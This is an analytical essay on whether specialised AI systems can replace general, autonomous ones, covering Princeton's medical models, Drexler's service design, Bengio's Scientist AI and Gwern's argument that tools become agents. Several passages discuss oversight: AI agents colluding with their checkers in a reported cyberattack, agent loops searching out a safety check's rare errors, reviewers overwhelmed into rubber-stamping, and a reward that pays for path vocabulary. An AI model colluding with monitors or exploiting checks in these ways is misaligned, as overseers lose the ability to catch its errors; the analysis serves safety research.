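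### Specialists that did not need a general model

The best counter-examples come from outside language. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points to Google DeepMind's Alpha systems. AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than general language models do. AlphaGeometry solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without learning from human demonstrations, and its successor trained on 300 million examples that a symbolic program had generated and verified.

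Belova and colleagues identify three things these systems have in common. Their developers could build the structure of the domain into a training environment, state the objective precisely and give automatic feedback on it, and check the results reliably. A chess program can play millions of games, and the rules determine the result of each one. Researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in the laboratory.

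Weather forecasting also fits fairly well, because there are long records of past weather and forecasters can check every forecast against the next day's weather. Driving is a less clear case. Michaud and colleagues mention self-driving cars as systems that don't need to train on a broad collection of text. That is a fair point about text, but as Aguirre observes, safe driving takes a good deal of general knowledge about the world. A driving system still has to learn this knowledge, even if it learns it from camera footage rather than text.

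Formal mathematics falls in between. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so checking a proof doesn't require a model's judgment. However, AlphaProof learned from problems that software had translated from English into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depends more clearly on a general model. The general DeepSeek-V3 breaks a theorem into smaller goals, and a specialised prover with 7 billion weights works on them.

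Belova and colleagues accept that many open-world domains do not meet their three conditions. Their proposal is an attempt to create such conditions in fields like medicine.

### The Princeton medical models

Belova and colleagues at Princeton University propose what they call domain-specific superintelligence. They want small language models, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion weights, that outperform the best human experts in one field. The main evidence that their training method works comes from two medical experiments by members of the same group.

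The method relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of things, such as "aspirin may treat heart attack". A chain of links makes a path. Diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, for example, and kidney disease causes anaemia. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, turned such paths into lessons:

1. A program picks a path of one to three links from a large medical graph that experts have curated.
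2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a short case about a patient and a multiple-choice question that someone can answer by following the path.
3. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out the reasoning from the case to the answer.
4. Two models check the result, and the program keeps the question only if both approve.

They produced 24,000 lessons this way and fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on them. A training run took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, far less than it takes to train a model of that size from scratch.

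To test the result, Dedhia and colleagues built ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 medical questions. Their model beat the other open models by 10 to 20%, and also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second comparison was somewhat unequal, because the open models, including theirs, were scored on a vote among up to 16 answers, while o3 and Gemini got one attempt. More importantly, Dedhia and colleagues built ICD-Bench from the same graph as the lessons, using much the same process. They removed lessons that followed exactly the same path as a test question, but deliberately allowed lessons and questions to share individual facts.

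Medical tests written by others are therefore more informative, and the gains on them were small. The figures below are for the original and fine-tuned models, both with voting.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | After the medical lessons |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| PubMedQA | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| MedMCQA | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Medical part of MMLU | 91.6% | 92.9% |

Dedhia and colleagues reply that these benchmarks mostly test recall, whereas their lessons teach a model to link facts. That may be right, but their own benchmark is then the main evidence for the ability they care about most.

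Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, went further with a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. They fine-tuned it on 19,660 lessons and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward, on another 5,000. A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. The model's written reasoning also earned up to 1.5 according to how much of the graph's path it mentioned:

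path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × hit, 1.5)

Coverage is the share of the words naming things on the path that appear in the reasoning. Hit is 1 if at least two of those words appear and 0 otherwise. Kansal and Jha then reduced the reward for repetitive answers.

The resulting model scored 83.62% on ICD-Bench, compared with 75.95% for a model that was only fine-tuned on the full set of lessons. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, the original Qwen model scored 19.94%, the fine-tuned model 48.93%, and the model trained with the full method 56.75%. The lessons used paths of at most three links, but the model scored 89.33% on questions with five links, ahead of the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the model had learned a general ability to combine facts.

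The result is impressive for a 14-billion-weight model, but there are reasons to be careful. The model scores higher on five-link questions than it does overall, which may mean they are easier for it, perhaps because a longer path puts more clues into the question. There are also only 225 five-link questions. The reward also favours answers that use the graph's vocabulary. Before any reduction for repetition, a wrong answer that mentioned everything on the path would earn 0.5, while a right answer that mentioned none of it would earn 0.1. A test built from the same graph will tend to make a model trained this way look better than it is, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had no such preparation.

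These experiments show that a cheap, focused curriculum can make a small model much better at a particular kind of medical question. They also fit the parity result quite well, since the lessons include both the simple links and the chains. In a version with 8 billion weights, reinforcement learning worked less well without the fine-tuning stage, which suggests the model needed the basic facts before it could learn to combine them.

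Belova and colleagues foresee thousands of specialists that people could run on phones, that would use orders of magnitude less energy per question than today's large models, and that together might make a single general model unnecessary. These forecasts go well beyond the two experiments, which cover only medicine, an unusually favourable field because experts had already spent years organising its knowledge into a graph. Dedhia and colleagues say the method still needs validation in areas such as law and banking, which lack a standard graph. The Princeton group's tool GraphMERT extracts graphs from text, but it needs a small graph to start from and uses a general language model to tidy up its output.

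### Where independent specialists are possible

The Princeton models are specialists in what they do well, but general models contributed to nearly every stage of making them.

| System | Where its training signal came from | What a general language model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Nothing |
| AlphaFold | Measured protein structures | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A program that checks proofs | Breaking theorems into smaller goals |
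| Michaud and colleagues' pruned Llama | Python files | The starting weights |
| Sasaki and colleagues' medical models | Medical instructions and answers | The starting weights and the text to forget |
| Dedhia and colleagues' medical model | A medical knowledge graph | The starting weights, the questions, the reasoning and the checking |

Specialised systems that don't depend on general ones seem feasible where the input has a fixed form, such as a board position or a protein sequence, and where measurements or a program can show whether the output is right. Games, protein structure, weather and probably much of engineering simulation meet both conditions. Driving mostly meets them, though the systems are very expensive to build. Formal proof meets them once someone has stated the problem in a formal language.

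Specialised systems are much harder to build without a general model when people describe what they want in ordinary language, or when only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. Medical advice, legal work, teaching and most office tasks are like this. The intermediate strategy depends on a general model for these tasks, at least with the methods available so far.

The general models this work needs already exist, which makes the dependence less damaging. The experiments above started from open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and the strongest teacher model they used, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. All of this work would still be possible under a ban on training more powerful general models. But the world would have to keep the existing general models, and people who wanted a general system could use those. Many of the specialised systems would also be general models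 underneath, so a rule permitting them would need limits on fine-tuning, as a halt would.

It's also uncertain how far specialised systems in these fields could improve once general models stopped improving. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this depends on what general ability consists of. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the useful ones into small systems and build on them. If its ability comes from a unified way of thinking, it may be very hard to make a narrow system as strong as the best general one. Their results don't show which is true. Skills shared neurons in many of their networks, but in a puzzle designed to have separate skills, the researchers could cleanly separate two of them with the right penalty.

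## Doing broad work without one autonomous general system

Many problems span several specialities. Deciding whether a new drug should go on sale, for example, requires chemistry, clinical evidence and law, so somebody has to decide which specialists to consult and how to reconcile their answers. Two designs are meant to do such work without a general system that pursues goals by itself. The composite system combines many limited parts. The other design is a general predictor, a single model with very broad knowledge that only estimates how likely claims are to be true.

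### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out the best-known composite design, Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler thought it more useful to ask what AI systems do, and answered that they provide services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. Earlier writers had mostly imagined advanced AI as a mind with goals.

A bounded service has a limited task, but its knowledge can be very broad. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but it produces only translations. Allowing broad knowledge makes this design easier to build than one that requires every model to be narrow. A medical specialist fine-tuned from a general model could still be a bounded service if it does only its task.

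Some services in the collection make new ones. Suppose a farmer wants to identify a crop disease that no existing system recognises. One service might gather images, another might train a model on them, and a third might test it. No single system has to be general, because the collection can produce the services it lacks. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities. He expects the services to eventually perform nearly every task at a superintelligent level.

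Drexler's design limits how people organise AI, but not how capable it becomes. He expects AI services to speed up AI research, which is recursive self-improvement spread across many systems. He thinks people can guide and monitor this research without approving every step. He also accepts that the services could help somebody build a dangerous AGI agent. Someone who wants to stop short of AGI can use his argument that agents are unnecessary, but will need another reason to think that nobody will build such an agent.

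### Following a drug through a composite system

The Princeton group's scheme shows how the parts might fit together. Belova and colleagues mention drug assessment only briefly, as a job for a legal specialist and a biochemistry specialist, but they describe the rest of their workflow in enough detail to work out how it would handle that job.

Suppose a health agency is considering a new diabetes drug for people with kidney disease. Its request goes to an orchestrator, a small language model with broad training in medicine. The orchestrator can ask the agency to clarify the request, for instance which patients it has in mind. It then divides the request into smaller questions and orders them. The pharmacology specialist may have to wait for the kidney specialist, because the safe dose depends on how well the patients' kidneys work.

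The specialists can consult each other. If they disagree, they debate, and each must support its position from its own knowledge graph. A verification stage then checks the combined answer against clinical guidelines, rules about dangerous drug combinations and the sources behind each claim. Belova and colleagues want this stage to rely on something other than the model that wrote the answer. The stage can send a question back to the specialists, or pass the case to a human expert if the uncertainty is high.

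| Step | Information it works from | What it can decide | Where its memory sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The request and the agency's clarifications | Whom to consult, in what order and with what context | A record of past cases |
| Specialists | Their own question and findings from other specialists | The answer to that question | Skills in the weights, facts in a knowledge graph |
| Verification | All the answers and their sources | Whether to accept, ask again or involve a person | Guidelines and safety rules |
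| Human expert | The proposed answer and any unresolved disagreements | Whether to approve the drug | The agency's own files |

People can read much of the system's memory, which is one advantage over a single large model. The graphs and the record of past cases grow with use while the weights can stay the same, so an auditor can inspect much of what the system has learned since its release. People can also trace a mistake to one specialist and replace that specialist without retraining the others.

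The orchestrator has more power than its role suggests because it chooses which specialists to consult. If it never consults a heart specialist, the remaining answers may all agree, and the verification stage may find nothing wrong. Belova and colleagues support routing with results from MasRouter, which improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% by sending tasks to models of suitable size. That gain is modest, and the results don't show how often an orchestrator would overlook an important question.

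The scheme also has no check on confident mistakes if only uncertain cases reach a person. For a decision as serious as approving a drug, the agency would need a fixed rule that a person always decides, however confident the system is.

### Whether limited parts can behave as an agent

Drexler argues that a system made of many agents isn't equivalent to one agent and needn't pursue any single goal, even if each part does. That seems right, but it only shows that such a system doesn't have to be an agent, and someone could still build one that is.

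In fact, Belova and colleagues describe how to do this. In the framework they adopt, the system repeats two calculations at each time step t:

observation: o(t) = P(s(t), M(t−1))

memory and action: (M(t), a(t)) = C(M(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

Here s is the state of the world and M is the system's memory. P turns the state into an observation, and C uses the observation, the old memory and the last action a to produce a new memory and the next action. Software then carries out the action, which changes the world, and the cycle repeats. Neither equation requires any one component to be general. If many specialists together supply C, and the memory contains a lasting goal, the whole system is an agent, because it pursues that goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

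Belova and colleagues want this for scientific research. They describe a cycle in which the system finds a gap in its knowledge graph, proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, and adds the result to the graph "without human intervention". They also expect agents to improve their own prompts, workflows and use of tools. That conflicts with Aguirre's condition that people keep control of how the parts connect.

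Agent-like behaviour might also appear without anyone designing it. Belova and colleagues cite Project Sid, in which hundreds of AI agents developed professions and trade networks that nobody had programmed. They present this as a benefit because it suggests that systems can divide up work by themselves. It is also a safety warning, but a limited one, because the systems in Project Sid were already agents. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

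Drexler is more confident that people can prevent collusion, in which the checkers cooperate with the systems they check. He argues that collusion is fragile and that people can disrupt it, for example by using checkers with different training and limiting what they can tell each other. Disrupting it requires real isolation, which OpenAI failed to achieve in July 2026, when supposedly separate agents coordinated a cyberattack. Those agents were much more alike than the varied services Drexler had in mind, so the incident doesn't refute him. But many of today's specialist systems come from the same few general models and may share blind spots, which makes the variety he relies on harder to get.

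### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that bounded services could do all the work. He published sceptical comments on Drexler's report in 2019 and developed a related argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Developers can train a system directly on a task when there are many examples and the results arrive quickly. For running a company, there are few examples to train on, and the results may take years. Ngo therefore expects an AI that can run a company to have learned general skills elsewhere and transferred them, much as human executives do. Dividing the job into parts doesn't help much, since setting a strategy and choosing senior staff both require the same broad understanding.

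Drexler's report contains two possible replies. One is that a model with broad knowledge can still be given a bounded task. It could understand business in general and only list the risks of a proposed merger. The other is that competition gives organisations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A director who receives excellent options from an AI service within minutes loses little by making the final choice herself.

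Developments since 2019 have supported Ngo's view of where ability comes from. Developers got broad competence from general training, and most specialised language systems are built on general models. But his argument doesn't show that such a model has to act alone, and Drexler's first reply still holds on that point. Drexler's second reply is weaker, because a firm makes many small decisions as well as a few strategic ones, and waiting for a person each time may be expensive.

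Aguirre, who supports composite systems, concedes in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, that they might take more engineering effort than a single large network. He proposes limiting computation to make the large network less attractive. He also warns that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. If he is right, developers are unlikely to choose composites for safety alone while a single network takes less effort to build.

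### Human review at high volume

A composite stays under human direction only if people have time to direct it. Belova and colleagues cite Genesis, a planned robotic laboratory that aims to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. One person reviewing every cycle in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, which isn't enough to understand a biology experiment.

Having software select the cases for review helps, but it can still miss errors and send reviewers many false alarms. For example, a system might give 10,000 answers a day, of which 1% are wrong. If its verification stage flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, a reviewer receives 585 cases a day, and 495 of them are false alarms. The other 10 wrong answers go out unreviewed. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms will probably start to approve cases by habit.

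*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a doctor who dismisses most warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

Drexler distinguishes between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. People could approve what a laboratory works on, limit its materials, and examine a random sample of its experiments. They could reserve full review for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving a new compound to a patient. This seems workable, but most steps would go unchecked, and someone would have to know in advance which ones are dangerous.

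### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has proposed a general model designed to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. People could use it for research, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help build stronger AI safely.

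*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact design. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 in *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the answer might be 0.05.

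An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it can learn to imitate people who lie or want power. To avoid this, the designers would first label measurements, proofs and the results of running code in the training data as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a company's website claims that a drug is safe, the data record that the company made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true by working out what would best explain all the evidence, including the company's statement.

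The target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from starting beliefs and a body of evidence:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Q is the Predictor's answer about statement y in context x, D is the labelled data, and P is the probability that perfect reasoning would give. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several such explanations. A user can then read the reasons as well as the estimated probability.

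The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Otherwise the Predictor could become accurate by influencing events to match its predictions, like a footballer who bets on his own team to lose and then plays badly. A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asks.

Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor also estimates the risk of releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The actual test compares the risk of answering, p, with the risk of staying silent, b:

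excess risk = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

If b were 1%, the excess would be about 3.7. The system refuses whenever the excess is above a limit that its designers choose.

### The safety argument and the evidence for it

Bengio and Richardson's paper also tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with this check in place. The main result is

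probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors can be grouped by approximate training error, with each weighted by how likely it is before training begins. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

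The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because a harmful plan would need many false reassurances that fit together, and few Predictors would produce them by chance. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards harmful consequences.

C seems to be the weaker point. Training might favour a network that plans internally, perhaps because planning helps it predict people who plan. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to give a coordinated set of wrong answers, which training penalises. That is a plausible reason to expect C to be small, but it doesn't measure C.

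Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it is confident. The 2026 paper accepts that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

The practical work is at a much earlier stage. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper lists what the data-labelling process must achieve but gives no finished method. In the experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers blanked out or added noise to an existing model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion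 weights could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This may help show whether models can detect that they are in training, but it doesn't test the Predictor, and the page includes no measurements of a working one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

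It takes very little code to turn a good predictor into an agent. A program lists possible actions and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal. It carries out the best one, records what happened, and starts again. At each step it chooses the action a that maximises

Q(goal | a, history)

The Predictor still only answers questions, but the whole system now pursues a goal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of affecting the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, but the loop restores both goal-directedness and affordances.

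Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their design puts any agency in outside code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that plans a software update. The Predictor estimates the risks, and the system allows the update only if they are below a set limit. This is an improvement on an ordinary agent because people can read the goal in the code instead of guessing what training put into the weights.

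However, a loop also searches for the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the safety check wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000. If someone proposes three harmful plans, the check will almost certainly reject them all. A program that tries 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and will carry one out if it scores best on the goal. The 2026 argument relies on harmful combinations of errors being rare, but a search can find rare combinations. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on the Predictor from their argument, along with honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and groups of interacting Predictors. LawZero says that agents are now a focus of its research.

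Scientist AI also doesn't fit neatly into the intermediate strategy. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told The Guardian a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. He therefore wants to train Scientist AI at the same scale as frontier models, which a freeze on large training runs would prevent unless it included an exception. The trained model would be general and extremely capable, and anyone who stole it could turn it into an agent by adding a loop.

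### What a guarantee could cover today

The guarantee Aguirre wants for autonomous systems is normal in other safety-critical fields. He hopes much of the evidence for it will come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down. He says this is possible now for fairly short programs and simple properties, and that AI could extend it to the software around a model and perhaps to the model itself.

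His description of the present is roughly right, though slightly understated. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools, and the proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The program that passes messages between an orchestrator and its specialists could be about that size. Engineers could plausibly prove that no specialist can reach the internet, or that the system can't issue an approval without an authorised person's signature. AI is getting much better at writing proofs that software can check, which should reduce the effort required.

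Neural networks are much harder to verify. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 neurons. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Later tools can handle far larger networks, but they mostly prove that small changes to an input, such as an image, leave the output unchanged. For a language model, the main obstacle is stating what to prove. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "gives sound medical advice", and better proof-writing doesn't provide one.

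Most of the evidence for the number Aguirre asks for would therefore have to come from testing. If a system passes n independent, realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of one failure in a million, they would need about three million such tests, and the result would apply only while conditions stayed the same. Adding a checker helps less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. If a specialist and its checker each miss 1% of dangerous side effects, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both come from the same general model, they may miss nearly the same 1%.

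For the diabetes drug, engineers might prove that the system can't approve anything without an official's signature, and they could measure how often its assessments of past cases are wrong. But they couldn't prove that the official will notice when a well-written assessment is wrong.

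## Why developers keep moving toward general and autonomous systems

Most buyers of AI have competitors, and a firm that waits for a person at every step may lose to one that doesn't. Firms may therefore choose more autonomous systems even if limited ones can do the work. A health agency doesn't face this pressure, so it can require an official's signature on every drug approval, however long that takes.

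### Gwern's argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that agents would displace tools. He argued that agents act faster and learn better.

The point about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save at most the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast.

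Human review slows a process by a larger proportion as the software gets faster. If an AI takes 9 minutes to draft an insurance decision and a person takes 1 minute to check it, removing the person makes the process 11% faster. If a later AI needs only 6 seconds for the draft and the check still takes 1 minute, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

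However, Amdahl's law is about delay, which doesn't always matter much. An insurer can hire fifty reviewers to work in parallel, so checking costs money but doesn't limit the number of cases. A drug regulator gains little from deciding in seconds if the clinical trials took years. The argument is strongest for areas like trading and cyberdefence, where each decision has to be fast.

Gwern argues that a system learns more from data it chooses. Suppose an AI has to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten tests. For a permitted error ε, the number of tests falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). This is a toy problem, and for some realistic experiments Gwern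 mentions improvements of 50% or more, which are useful but much smaller.

He extends the argument to other choices, such as how long to work on a hard input or how to design the network. His example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the extra ability is worth its cost or risk.

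"Action" can mean very different things. A system that picks its own training examples makes choices inside a computer, without needing access to outside resources such as a bank account. A developer can also let a system act freely during training and then sell it as a tool. AlphaGo learned from a huge number of its own moves, but it can only play Go. The argument that systems learn by acting is therefore a good reason to train them that way, but a weaker reason to sell autonomous products.

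Gwern would probably reply that training and use are hard to separate. Google Maps presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase use, while drivers follow its directions without much thought. He suggests that it has in practice become an agent whose goal is website traffic. That seems exaggerated for a route planner, but it's a fair warning about any tool whose advice people follow automatically.

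### Bostrom's incentives and the bitter lesson

Gwern quotes a related argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special software for each, and that some of the tasks would change before such a project was finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would avoid both problems, so the reward for building it is large. He considered automating software development especially valuable, and also dangerous, because the software could then improve itself.

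Fine-tuning has made specialised products much cheaper to build, so covering thousands of tasks with them looks more feasible than it did in 2014. But most of these products still start from a general model.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar path. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

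A general method can produce a very narrow system, so Sutton's lesson is not necessarily a reason to expect general models to win, although people often cite it as one. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, fits the lesson but only plays board games. The lesson counts against hand-built specialists, such as a medical system in which experts write all the rules, but not against specialists that learn from large amounts of data in their own field.

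Sutton attributes the pattern to the steadily falling cost of computing, which rewards methods that can use more of it. If a law or a shortage of chips stopped the growth in available computing, building human knowledge into AI systems would become more useful.

### OpenAI's specialist programmer

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialized system with a later general model. The specialized system, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a selection procedure designed by people. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs, grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per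 problem, the same limit as human contestants.

o3, a general model, used no procedure designed for the contest. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points.

| System | Preparation for contests | Olympiad score with 50 submissions | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | Not reported | 1673 |
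| o1-ioi | Extra programming training and a hand-designed selection procedure | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 | None designed by hand | 395.64 | 2724 |

During training, o3 learned to do some of what people had designed for o1-ioi, which looks very much like an example of Sutton's lesson. When answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of its faster solution.

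But o3 was newer than the specialised model and had much more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI tested it on the olympiad problems after the event. Specialising also helped a great deal, raising o1's rating by 541 points, and the move to o3 added another 510. A company that specialised the best model of its day would have been ahead until the next model arrived.

It could then have specialised the next one. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar hand-designed procedure with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and reached gold medal level at the 2025 olympiad. So hand-designed procedures were still useful after o3, though they needed a strong general model.

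### Who wins in medicine

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons of specialized and general AI because companies sell AI tools made for doctors. One of these, OpenEvidence, answers clinical questions using medical literature. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared it and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version published in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

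General models beat specialised medical tools in all three parts of a comparison. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the specialised tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The third part used questions doctors had asked in practice. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer complained that the study's first draft had fundamental flaws that undermined its conclusions.

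Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialities without knowing which system had written each answer. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

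However, OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted finished. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is enough to judge whether an answer looks useful but probably not to check its facts. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

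Feng and colleagues note that the earlier study took its real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service, whereas theirs came from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the kind of system that the doctors had originally asked performed better. The source of the questions can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on accuracy on an independent benchmark. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that there is little evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

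Comparisons of models are easier to reconcile than comparisons of finished products. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. But *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and the medical versions did better on most tests. As in programming, specialising a model improved it, but a much stronger general model could still beat it.

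General models may not keep extending their lead so easily. *LiveClin* (2026) found that newer or larger models didn't reliably reason better about clinical cases, and concluded that further progress needs work specific to medicine. The best models it tested, o3 and GPT-5, are old by late 2026, so this may already have changed.

All these tests are about breadth, not autonomy. OpenEvidence and a chatbot both answer a doctor's question, and the doctor decides what to do, so a win for the chatbot doesn't show that hospitals would be better off with an agent.

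### Science and forecasting

In science, specialized AI systems have done well at predicting protein structure and forecasting the weather. Lam and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast can't forecast an election, because that requires reading the news.

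*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system for questions like that, built from general models, a news search and some fine-tuning. Its average error score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 for the combined forecasts of human crowds. The system was specialised for forecasting, but it needed a general model as its base.

### The cost of one model and of many

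A general model is expensive to train, but its developer can spread the cost over many markets. Let G be the cost of training it, A the cost of adapting it to one market, and S the cost of building a specialist from scratch. The general model is cheaper to develop when the number of markets, n, satisfies

n > G / (S − A)

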